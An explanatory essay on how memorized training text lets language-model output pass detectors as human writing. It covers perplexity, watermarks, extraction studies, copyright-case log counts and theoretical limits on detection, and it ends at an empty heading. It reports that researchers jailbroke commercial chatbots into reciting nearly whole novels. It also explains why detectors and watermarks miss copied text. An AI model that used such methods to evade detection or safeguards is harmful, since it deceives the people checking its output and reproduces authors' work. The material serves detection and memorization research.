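# How memorized human text lets AI output pass as human writing

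## What memorized text is and how AI writing is checked

Memorized text is a passage from a language model's training data that the model can reproduce word for word, or nearly so. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set a model to leave a hidden statistical mark in whatever it wrote, then gave it the start of a sports report. The model continued with the real article's words, and the test for the mark did not detect it.

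Teachers, editors and online platforms use several methods to tell AI writing from human writing, and memorized text interferes with them in different ways. These differences stem from how a model produces text.

### Tokens, perplexity and entropy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds at least 50,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick greedily, always taking the most probable token, or draw at random, weighted by the probabilities. With random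 draws, the same prompt can lead to different continuations.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. To compute it, take the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, invert it, and take the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens. The root makes long and short texts comparable:

perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

*N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, calculates perplexity for a language of three words: red, blue and green. The text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3 on this text, the same as for three equally likely options at every step. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other colours 0.1 each. It assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, for a perplexity of 1.89. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that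 predicts every token with certainty. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same sentence can score low with one model and high with another.

Entropy describes the whole distribution before a token is chosen. In bits, the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. The four probabilities after "So long and thanks for" give about 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits of an even four-way split. If one token had a probability of 0.99 and one other token had the rest, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits.

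A text's log-perplexity under a model can differ greatly from the model's average entropy over that text. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) describes a toy model with two tokens that repeats its previous token with probability 0.9. Its entropy is 0.47 bits at every step. Under this model, a text that only repeats one token has a perplexity of about 1.1, and a text that alternates between the two has a perplexity of 10. Neither text is typical of the model's output. The paper also proves that when a model generates a long text by random draws, the text's log-perplexity is almost certainly close to the model's average entropy over the text. A long text whose log-perplexity is far above that average is therefore unlikely to have come from that model.

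### Why repeated text becomes memorized

Researchers look for memorized text by prompting a model, because nobody can yet read the passages directly from its parameters. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable if it follows some prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, outputs the string exactly when always picking the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) defines memorization more broadly. A model has memorized a piece of training data if it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. By this definition,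 memorization happens during training, whether or not anyone ever gets the model to output the passage. The paper uses "extraction" only for getting a model to output such a copy on purpose. It calls any output of such a copy, intended or not, "regurgitation", which can also be called "reproduction".

Many real cases of memorized text are near-exact copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann print a passage from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, beside the New York Times article that it copies. The newspaper wrote of the city's "signature yellow cabs", and the model's version omits "signature". A reader who knew the article would still recognize the passage at once.

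Models memorize text because of the way developers train them. Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the data, given the tokens before it. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) traces verbatim reproduction to this objective. When a quotation or an advertisement appears on hundreds of web pages, training raises the probability of the same sequence of tokens hundreds of times, while a sentence that occurs once contributes only one small adjustment among billions.

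*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and extractable memorization the most widely corroborated result in this literature. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from several models and counted how often sequences from the training data appeared. A sequence with ten copies in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy, far more than the tenfold difference that proportional growth would predict. The models rarely reproduced most sequences that occurred only once.

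Counts of this kind leave doubt about whether repetition causes memorization, since text that people copy often may also be easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed that doubt in *Hubble* by randomly choosing which book passages, biographies and other texts to insert into training data, and how many times each appeared, from once to 256 times. Memorization rose with the number of copies. For the same number of copies, it was weaker in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion, so memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data. Timing also mattered, since the finished model had not retained the texts when the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training.

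As a model memorizes a passage, the entropy of its predictions along that passage falls, because the probability that was spread over several plausible tokens shifts to the one the passage contains. The effect is clearest with random strings, where grammar and meaning don't help predict the next token. In the experiments of *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models were trained repeatedly on such strings. Entropy rose to a peak while the models were still guessing, then dropped to zero as they came to predict the specific token at each position. The effect is milder in ordinary language. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares 10,000 sentences and finds lower entropy where a model is generating memorized ones. Entropy can come very close to zero on a famous book. Mudireddy and colleagues measured an average of 0.11 bits on an excerpt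 from *Alice in Wonderland* with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 99% on each correct next token.

Even if a model gives each correct token a 99% probability, random sampling may not reproduce a long passage. The chance of sampling 100 correct tokens in a row is about 37%, and Mudireddy and colleagues expect a sampled version of the excerpt to diverge from the original after about 100 tokens. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, continues to copy the text as long as the correct token ranks first.

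Low entropy has other causes too. Any competent model will correctly continue a run of consecutive numbers it has never seen. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages exactly, mostly number sequences, stock phrases and similar text. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%, so most of its exact completions came from memory.

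### Five kinds of check

Likelihood-based detectors measure how probable a text is under a language model. If the text's perplexity, which is lower for more probable text, falls below some threshold, the detector classifies it as machine-written, on the assumption that models output text to which they assign high probability. The method needs no labelled examples, but it does need access to a model's probabilities. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good ...*, points out that this is a problem when the model is proprietary, frequently updated or unknown.

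A trained classifier learns from a large collection of texts labeled "human" or "AI", much as a spam filter learns from sorted mail. It then estimates which group a new text resembles more. The developer doesn't need to know which model wrote the text, but accuracy drops when the text differs from the training examples, and those examples become more dated with each new generation of models.

A watermark has to be added while the text is being generated. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens. Anyone who has the rule can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Watermarked text contains far more of them than ordinary text, which has about as many as chance predicts. The method needs the model provider's cooperation,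 and it can't identify text from models that don't add the watermark.

Lookup checks search for a text in an archive of known writing, such as books and news articles, or in a log of a model's past outputs. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, list retrieval among the established families of detection methods. Providers can also check an archive before a user sees the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention systems that compare outputs with a database of copyrighted works.

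Human readers judge text by its style and whether it makes sense, and their skill varies widely. Tewari notes that people who use AI writing tools heavily can spot AI text accurately, and that a panel of readers has outperformed automated tools in a controlled setting, but few people have that expertise and individual judgments can be inconsistent.

### Error rates

All five can make two kinds of error. A false positive is human writing flagged as AI, and a false negative is AI output passed as human. Most methods produce a score, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that, at a strict threshold, their watermark test would wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000; in one run it missed 1.6% of 507 marked texts. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, but for a student facing an accusation, the kind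 matters more than the total. Geng and Poibeau give the example of a detector that is 85% accurate, whose 15% of errors could be false positives or false negatives.

### Who composed the words, and what output them

These definitions assume that each text is either human or AI. Geng and Poibeau found no consistent definition of "LLM-generated text" in the research. They observe that it differs from human writing in how it was produced, while the checker usually has only the finished text. The question "is this AI text?" combines two questions, who composed the words and what output them. For most writing, the answer to both is the same. A novelist composes and types a paragraph, and a chatbot composes and outputs a product description. Pasting that description into a web page does not change its origin.

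Memorized text is composed by a person but output by a model. Here, a reporter composed the sports story, and a model output the copy. One definition that Geng and Poibeau collect covers any natural language text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". Under that definition the copy is AI text, although a person chose every word of it. A yes-or-no verdict on the copy can't be right about both who composed it and what output it. Passing it as human is a false negative if the check is meant to detect model output, and flagging it as AI is a false positive if the check is meant to detect text that a model composed.

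The reason for checking a text determines whether it matters who composed it or whether a model output it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention developers who want to keep synthetic text out of future training data because it is often worse than human writing. These developers care about who composed the text, and a faithful copy of a reporter's article does little harm beyond adding a duplicate. A platform looking for automated accounts needs to know whether a model output the text. A teacher who wants to see a student's own understanding has reason to object whether a person or a model composed the passage, because the student did not write it, and a verdict of "human" would wrongly clear the student.

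A watermark or a match in a model's log is evidence that the model output the text. If the text also appears in an archive older than the model, that is evidence that someone else composed it. Likelihood-based detectors, trained classifiers and human readers work from the wording, which is the same in a newspaper article and a model's verbatim copy of it.

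## How much human text language models reproduce

Most people who use a chatbot want something like a cover letter, a tutorial or an explanation of how a microwave heats food, and are not trying to make it recite text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measured how much existing text appears in answers to such requests. Other researchers have tried to extract as much memorized text as possible, and some have recovered nearly whole books. The results differ enormously, partly because the researchers gave the models different tasks and partly because they used different definitions of a match.

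### Ordinary requests

Aerni and colleagues gave 3,696 harmless prompts to eleven chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The prompts covered 15 writing tasks, including satire, travel blogs, film reviews and encyclopedia articles. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers instead searched a 10-terabyte archive of public web text that ran up to March 2022.

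For each character in an answer, the researchers looked for the longest string containing it that also appeared verbatim in the archive. If that string had at least 50 characters, roughly nine words, the character counted as reproduced. The overlap rate is the percentage of an answer's characters that were reproduced. The researchers adjusted for wording that a model could have copied from the prompt.

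The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The models may have reproduced more than the search found, because the archive lacks private sources and anything newer than March 2022. The researchers also ran the search on about 73,000 real conversations, most of them with older models, and found similar rates, which makes it less likely that the result came from an odd choice of prompts.

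Nine words is a short match, though, and the overlap rate counts common phrases the same as rare ones. GPT-4o produced the fragment "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Llama 3.1 8B produced "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write without having read it somewhere.

To distinguish memorization from stock phrasing, the researchers asked models for news articles about real events, some from before each model's training cutoff and some from after it. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. A model can't have memorized coverage of events after its cutoff, so the difference points to memorization. The remaining overlap for later events could be stock phrasing or text memorized from older articles.

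Long matches were much rarer. Nearly every answer contained a 30-character match, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest matches examined contained code, so the figures for very long matches overstate how often a teacher or editor would see a copied page of prose. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing text combined from several sources.

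Writing that explains or informs had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, depending on the model. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the short stories that models wrote for prompts from a Reddit writing forum contained no 50-character match.

Telling a model to be original reduces copying on average. When a system prompt (standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) discouraged copying, the Llama models' overlap fell from around 16% to around 6%, and the GPT and Claude models' overlap fell by at least three percentage points. Some answers still contained strings of 600 to 700 characters from the web.

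### The human baseline

People reuse phrases too, so a model's overlap rate means little unless we compare it with the rate for human writing. To match three of their tasks, Aerni and colleagues collected texts that people had posted after the models' training cutoffs: stories from the same Reddit forum, answers from a forum where people explain things simply, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb.

The median human overlap rate was zero on each of the three tasks, meaning that more than half of the writers produced no 50-character string found in the archive. The models' medians were as high as 7.5%. Only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only on creative writing.

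The human-written film reviews had a median overlap of zero but an average of over 7%, because a small number of reviewers had copied nearly everything. The researchers checked the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap by hand and found that 101 contained verbatim copies of older IMDb reviews and another 21 were copied from other websites. People did the most extreme copying of film reviews in the study. Frequent short overlaps are more typical of models, but a very long match can just as easily come from a human plagiarist.

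### Chat logs in the copyright cases

The models in that study date from 2024. The largest searches of real conversations since then come from copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which both sides hired experts to look for the plaintiffs' work in chat logs.

According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that the news publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. The expert figure for the New York Times was 0.00011%, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. In the parallel case over books, OpenAI put the rate at 0.00007% at most, with a typical length of "a few dozen words", according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors'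 US copyright claims* (2026).

Microsoft reported comparable numbers for its Copilot assistant. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, describes a search of 8.2 million conversations in which 24 responses shared at least 30 words with one of the books in the lawsuit. Only 10 of the 212 books produced any match. The publishers' expert found many more matches for news, with 59,545 logs (about 0.7%) sharing at least 16 words with the publishers' articles. But that search concerned articles used for "grounding", in which the software fetches a page and gives it to the model while it answers, so the matching words may not have come from the model's memory. The sample also included only conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites, so it is not typical of Copilot use.

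The overlap rate of 7 to 15% and the rate of one conversation in 800,000 are compatible because they measure different things. Aerni and colleagues counted nine-word matches with anything on the web, while the experts in the lawsuits looked for verbatim copies of the plaintiffs' works. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, but that is still a small part of what a model trains on. If a chatbot recited software licences, Bible verses or Wikipedia, the text would raise the overlap rate without adding to the New York Times's count.

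The logs themselves are also disputed. In July 2026 the news organizations asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs. Their motion, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), asks the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief that October, and PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the court had not ruled.

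Even a much more generous count would leave the rate low. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 of 20 million conversations, might support their case. The true figure could be higher if the deleted logs were very different from the surviving ones, which nobody outside the case can check.

### Extracting text on purpose

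Extraction studies test what a determined person could get out of a model. The first practical demonstration came in 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and eleven co-authors examined 1,800 sequences that GPT-2 had generated. As Rijo recounts, they confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim copies of training data, some with people's contact details. Chatbots resisted the same methods because their developers had trained them to hold a conversation instead of continuing a text. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an input that made ChatGPT stop conversing and output training data at 150 times the normal rate. They counted a string as extracted only if at least 50 tokens in a row, around 38 words, exactly matched a large archive of web text.

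In these attacks, the researchers did not know in advance which passages they would get. The usual test of whether a string is extractable instead prompts the model with the opening of a known passage. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes that test as a loose upper bound on the memorized text an attacker could recover, since an attacker would not normally have the openings. Attacks without the openings give a loose lower bound.

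Both approaches had mostly produced averages over many unrelated passages, which can't show an author whether a model has memorized a particular book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 14 open-weight models on 200 individual books. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and read off the probability of every token. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training.

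Their procedure slides a window along the book. Each window holds 100 tokens, and the next window starts ten characters further on, so *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 of them. The first 50 tokens serve as the prompt. The researchers then calculate the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = P(w₅₁ | w₁ … w₅₀) × P(w₅₂ | w₁ … w₅₁) × … × P(w₁₀₀ | w₁ … w₉₉)

They count the passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Because p is the product of 50 token probabilities, it is tiny unless nearly all of them are high. If a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is only about 0.5%. To reach 0.1%, the correct tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 87%. Ordinary unmemorized prose is almost never that predictable for 50 tokens in a row.

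Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers got it to output a nearly perfect copy of the entire Harry Potter book from just the first few words of the first chapter.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they don't reveal their probabilities and have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They supplied a short passage from the start of a book and checked whether the model continued it roughly as the author had. If it did, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused, reached the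 end or used up the budget. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Jailbreak used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
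| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. GPT-4.1's low figure reflects its refusals as much as how much of the book it memorized, since it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Even so, 4% of the book is about 3,200 words.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet output more than 94% of each of four books, two in copyright (the Harry Potter book and *1984*) and two in the public domain (*The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*). The copies weren't exact. The *Gatsby* output, for example, included long repeated stretches. Extracting the Harry Potter book cost about $120.

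Most of the other runs produced far less, usually 10% of the book or less. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is still about 3,700 words because the novel is so long. All four models failed at the first step on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan, and on a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers included as a control because it was too recent to be in the training data.

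These books are not a fair sample of literature, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. They also mainly report the run that recovered the most text. Their work shows that a commercial model with safeguards can hold a whole novel and output it, but not how many novels such models hold. The failures with *The Duchess War* suggest that being available in pirated collections is not enough for a model to memorize a book.

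### What counts as a match

A copy of a novel sampled from a model will contain small errors, so Ahmed and colleagues could not require a perfect match. They also had to avoid counting common phrases as copying. Their software finds every run of words that appears in both the book and the output, in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score, which they call near-verbatim recall, is the number of matching words in the passages that remain divided by the number of words in the book. Words inside the gaps don't count, and neither does text that comes out in the wrong order.

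This rule excludes imitation. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the same characters, monsters and much the same events, but in different sentences, so it scored exactly zero. A fan would recognize the story, but none of it is memorized text as the term is used here, because the model composed the wording.

Most other studies have required the output to match the original token for token, which leads to a serious undercount. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage with exactly the right 50 tokens. Its greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, so the usual yes-or-no test would record the passage as not memorized. If near-verbatim versions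 count as well, the chance is at least 71.6%.

The researchers count an output as "near-verbatim" if it is at most five edits away from the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Adding up the probabilities of all such versions is impractical, because there are over a trillion of them even with a limit of two replacements. Instead, the researchers use a search that keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished versions that are within five edits of the original. The search may miss some versions, so the true total may be higher.

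Llama 2 70B has no chance of producing one passage of *Gatsby* exactly as the test copy prints it, but at least an 86.3% chance of producing it nearly verbatim. This can happen because the researchers follow the common practice of sampling only from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step. If the test copy contains a single token outside those 40, the exact passage becomes impossible. The difference is often trivial. In another passage missed by the exact test, it is only a space after the dash in "money—that", and the near-verbatim probability is 77.7%. In total, 1,289 of the book's overlapping windows had zero exact probability but passed the 0.1% threshold once small edits were allowed.

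The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia. The model had memorized 0.61% of them by the greedy, exact test, and 2.57% when the test also counted near-verbatim versions and accounted for random sampling. The broader test found almost nothing in Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff, so the higher figure isn't just coincidence.

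Short matches cause the opposite error. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 that were too new to be in it. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the old passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, which it could not have memorized. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore just good guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, so the problem nearly disappeared.

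Some of the overlap in responses to ordinary requests must also be guessing. Aerni and colleagues equate 50 tokens with 150 to 200 characters, so their 50-character matches are only about 12 to 17 tokens long. The Wikipedia experiment can't be used to estimate how much of this overlap is guessing, because there the model was given the true opening of each passage. Matches of 100 characters or more are better evidence of memorization, but they are much rarer.

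A more fundamental objection to treating exact output as proof is that a model may produce a text without having trained on an exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers trained a model further on altered versions of a target text, such as a tweet by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. None of the altered versions shared a run of n tokens with the original, yet after a few steps of training the model could complete the original word for word. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that work of this kind overlooks near-duplicates, since training on a slightly changed copy is, for practical purposes, training on the text. The dispute matters less for provenance than it does in court, because either way a person wrote the tweet and a model output it.

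### What models hold and what they output unasked

Llama 3.1 70B has memorized far more of some books than anyone could get it to recite. To measure this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each book with one by the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They removed older material that the newer books quoted, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is quoted repeatedly in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the book paired with *The Hunger Games*. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to each 50-token stretch of the newer book and used the highest as their threshold. If a stretch of the older book scores above that threshold, the researchers conclude that the model memorized it, because predictable style is a poor explanation for such a high score.

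By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

But the probability thresholds were tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Most of what the model has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* will therefore never reach a reader or a detector. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the recoverable share of the book falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or 18.7% with near-verbatim versions included.

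Reaching even 12.3% requires someone to supply the 50 tokens that come before each passage and then try repeatedly. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared prompts that give this kind of help with more innocent ones. They tested three open models, the largest being OLMo 3 32B, and searched for the outputs in each model's complete training data rather than in a stand-in archive. They counted an output if it shared at least 50 tokens in a row with the training data.

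When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4 to 0.9% of outputs contained such a match. The rate was 1.4 to 2.8% when the prompt was a sentence that resembled the training data but didn't appear in it, and 9.0 to 13.6% when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document. Most of the matches in that last group came from a different document from the one in the prompt, so checking only for the expected continuation would have missed them.

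With no prompt, between 1.9% and 41.4% of a model's outputs contained a long match, with OLMo 3 the highest. Much of this text was boilerplate that occurs many times in the training data: software licences, coding exercises, web page templates and, for a model trained on Danish, formulaic notices from old newspapers. Repetition does not fully explain the matches, because two of the models also reproduced passages that occur only once in the data, about as often as when they were given a real opening.

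These were base models, which continue text and are not trained as chat assistants, so the percentages may not carry over to the products that most people use. The lawsuits provide a rough comparison for those products. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract articles from OpenAI's models, including some models that are not public. According to Rijo, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works at issue, and on average less than 4.4% of each. OpenAI's expert counted 24 cases in the 20 million ordinary conversations discussed earlier.

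Much everyday use falls between an innocent sentence and a copied opening. People ask about a book by its title, or request something in the style of a named author, without quoting the original. Barmina and colleagues did not test prompts like these and leave them to future work.

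## Why identical words cannot show who produced them

A checker who sees only the wording cannot tell a model's verbatim copy from the original. The checker can still estimate the odds, because models may recite a passage more or less often than people quote it. A statistic called the likelihood ratio makes the best possible use of that information, so its limits apply to every detector that works from the wording.

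### The likelihood ratio

Let M be a model, Q human writing as a whole, and x a text. P_M(x) is the probability that the model outputs x, and P_Q(x) is the probability that a person writes x, whether by composing it or by copying it. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

A ratio of 5 means that x is five times as common in the model's output as in human writing. A detector based on the ratio flags every text whose ratio is above some threshold.

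The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, shows that no other test catches more of the model's output for the same rate of false positives. Suppose a school will accept flagging 1% of human writing. Adding a text x to the list of texts to flag raises the share of human writing flagged by P_Q(x) and the share of the model's output caught by P_M(x). The school therefore catches the most model output if it starts with the texts that have the highest ratio P_M(x)/P_Q(x) and works down until it reaches the 1% limit.

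Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly. P_M(x) can be computed for an open model, but nobody knows how often people write a given paragraph, so detectors have to estimate the denominator or ignore it. A simple perplexity threshold ignores it, which is a serious flaw for memorized text because the passages that models memorize are often ones that people also reproduce.

Suppose a website receives 10,000 documents from a model and 10,000 from people. On average, two of the model's documents and one of the people's consist only of the same passage. The likelihood ratio is 2, and the chance that any given copy came from the model is 2/3.

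No test of the words alone can do better, because the three copies are the same string and must all get the same label. Labeling them AI is wrong for one copy, and labeling them human is wrong for two. A better detector model, more training examples or more computing power would not change this.

The 2/3 chance also depends on how much of the stream comes from the model. The odds that a copy came from the model are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds that a document picked at random did. If the model supplies only a tenth of the documents, those starting odds are 1 to 9. The same passage, with the same likelihood ratio of 2, then has odds of 2 to 9, or about an 18% chance, of coming from the model, so a person is the more likely source.

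*RepreGuard* (2025), which introduces a detector based on a model's internal activity, describes output taken directly from training data as "virtually indistinguishable" from human writing and says that trying to tell them apart is futile. That is slightly too strong, because if models recite a passage far more often than people quote it, its appearance is some evidence that a model produced it. The paper did not test its detector on output copied from training data. Its check for memorization used Reddit posts from after a model's training cutoff and showed that the detector can recognize human writing the model has never seen.

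### A limit on every detector

The amount by which copying would lower a detector's overall accuracy depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the model's output and human writing, which cannot be judged from a single passage. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the share of the model's output that falls in the set and the share of human writing that does. It is 0 if the model and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

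The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is the largest possible difference between the chance that an AI text falls in a given set of texts and the chance that a human text does. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI text it catches can exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by at most TV. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives the best possible accuracy on an even mix of AI and human text as ½(1 + TV).

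Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for AUROC, a common score for detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of AI text caught against the share of human text wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves. For a detector that guesses, the curve is a diagonal line with area 1/2 beneath it. A better detector's curve can rise above the diagonal by at most TV at any point, which adds at most TV to the area. But no detector can catch more than 100% of AI text, so the part of the added area above 100% must be subtracted. That part is a triangle with two sides of length TV, and its area is the last term, TV²/2.

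If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. For a detector to catch 90% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text, the TV must be at least 0.89.

Now suppose that a share m of the model's outputs are complete human texts, chosen at random from everything that people write. These outputs have the same distribution as human writing, so they add nothing to the difference between the two. Only the remaining share, 1 − m, contributes, and TV shrinks to (1 − m) × TV. Starting from an illustrative TV of 0.98, the limits are:

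| Share of outputs copied (m) | TV | Limit from the formula | Limit for random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.993 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The last column is lower because the formula covers every possible pair of distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs reach the limit exactly, but random copying does not. Any detector that compares a randomly copied human text with another random human text will rank the copy higher only half the time. If its AUROC is A on text that the model composed, its overall AUROC is (1 − m)A + m/2, which gives the last column when A is close to 1.

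By the same reasoning, a detector set to flag 1% of human writing would flag 1% of these copies and pass the other 99% as human.

The values of m in the table are far higher than those seen in ordinary use. Aerni and colleagues found even a 1,000-character match in only about one answer in 10,000. If one output in 10,000 were a complete copy, TV would fall from 0.98 to about 0.9799. A benchmark of ordinary output would not show such a small change, even though the detector could not reliably judge the copies.

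Nobody can calculate the true total variation (TV) for real documents either, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues roughly estimated it by sorting tokens into five groups and comparing the resulting sequences. By this measure, text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human web text than text from smaller ones.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that detection is still possible when the total variation distance is small. If a checker has independent samples from the same source, the distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the sentences of a document are not independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write an assignment several times.

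A longer sample helps even less when the text is copied. Once the first lines identify the source, a person copying it and a model reciting it will both produce the expected next word almost every time, so each additional word multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1. A hundred posts from one account are more useful, if most of them are not copies.

These calculations also treat human writing as a single distribution. Garland points out that a university has many writers, and that the assessor usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. In one illustration, the TV between a model's output and the work of 10% of students is at most 0.05. Any detector that catches 80% of AI text must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all students' work on average. Quotation varies between groups too. A line from the Psalms probably appears more often in seminary essays than in engineering reports,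 so its likelihood ratio would differ between the two.

### Why famous passages are different

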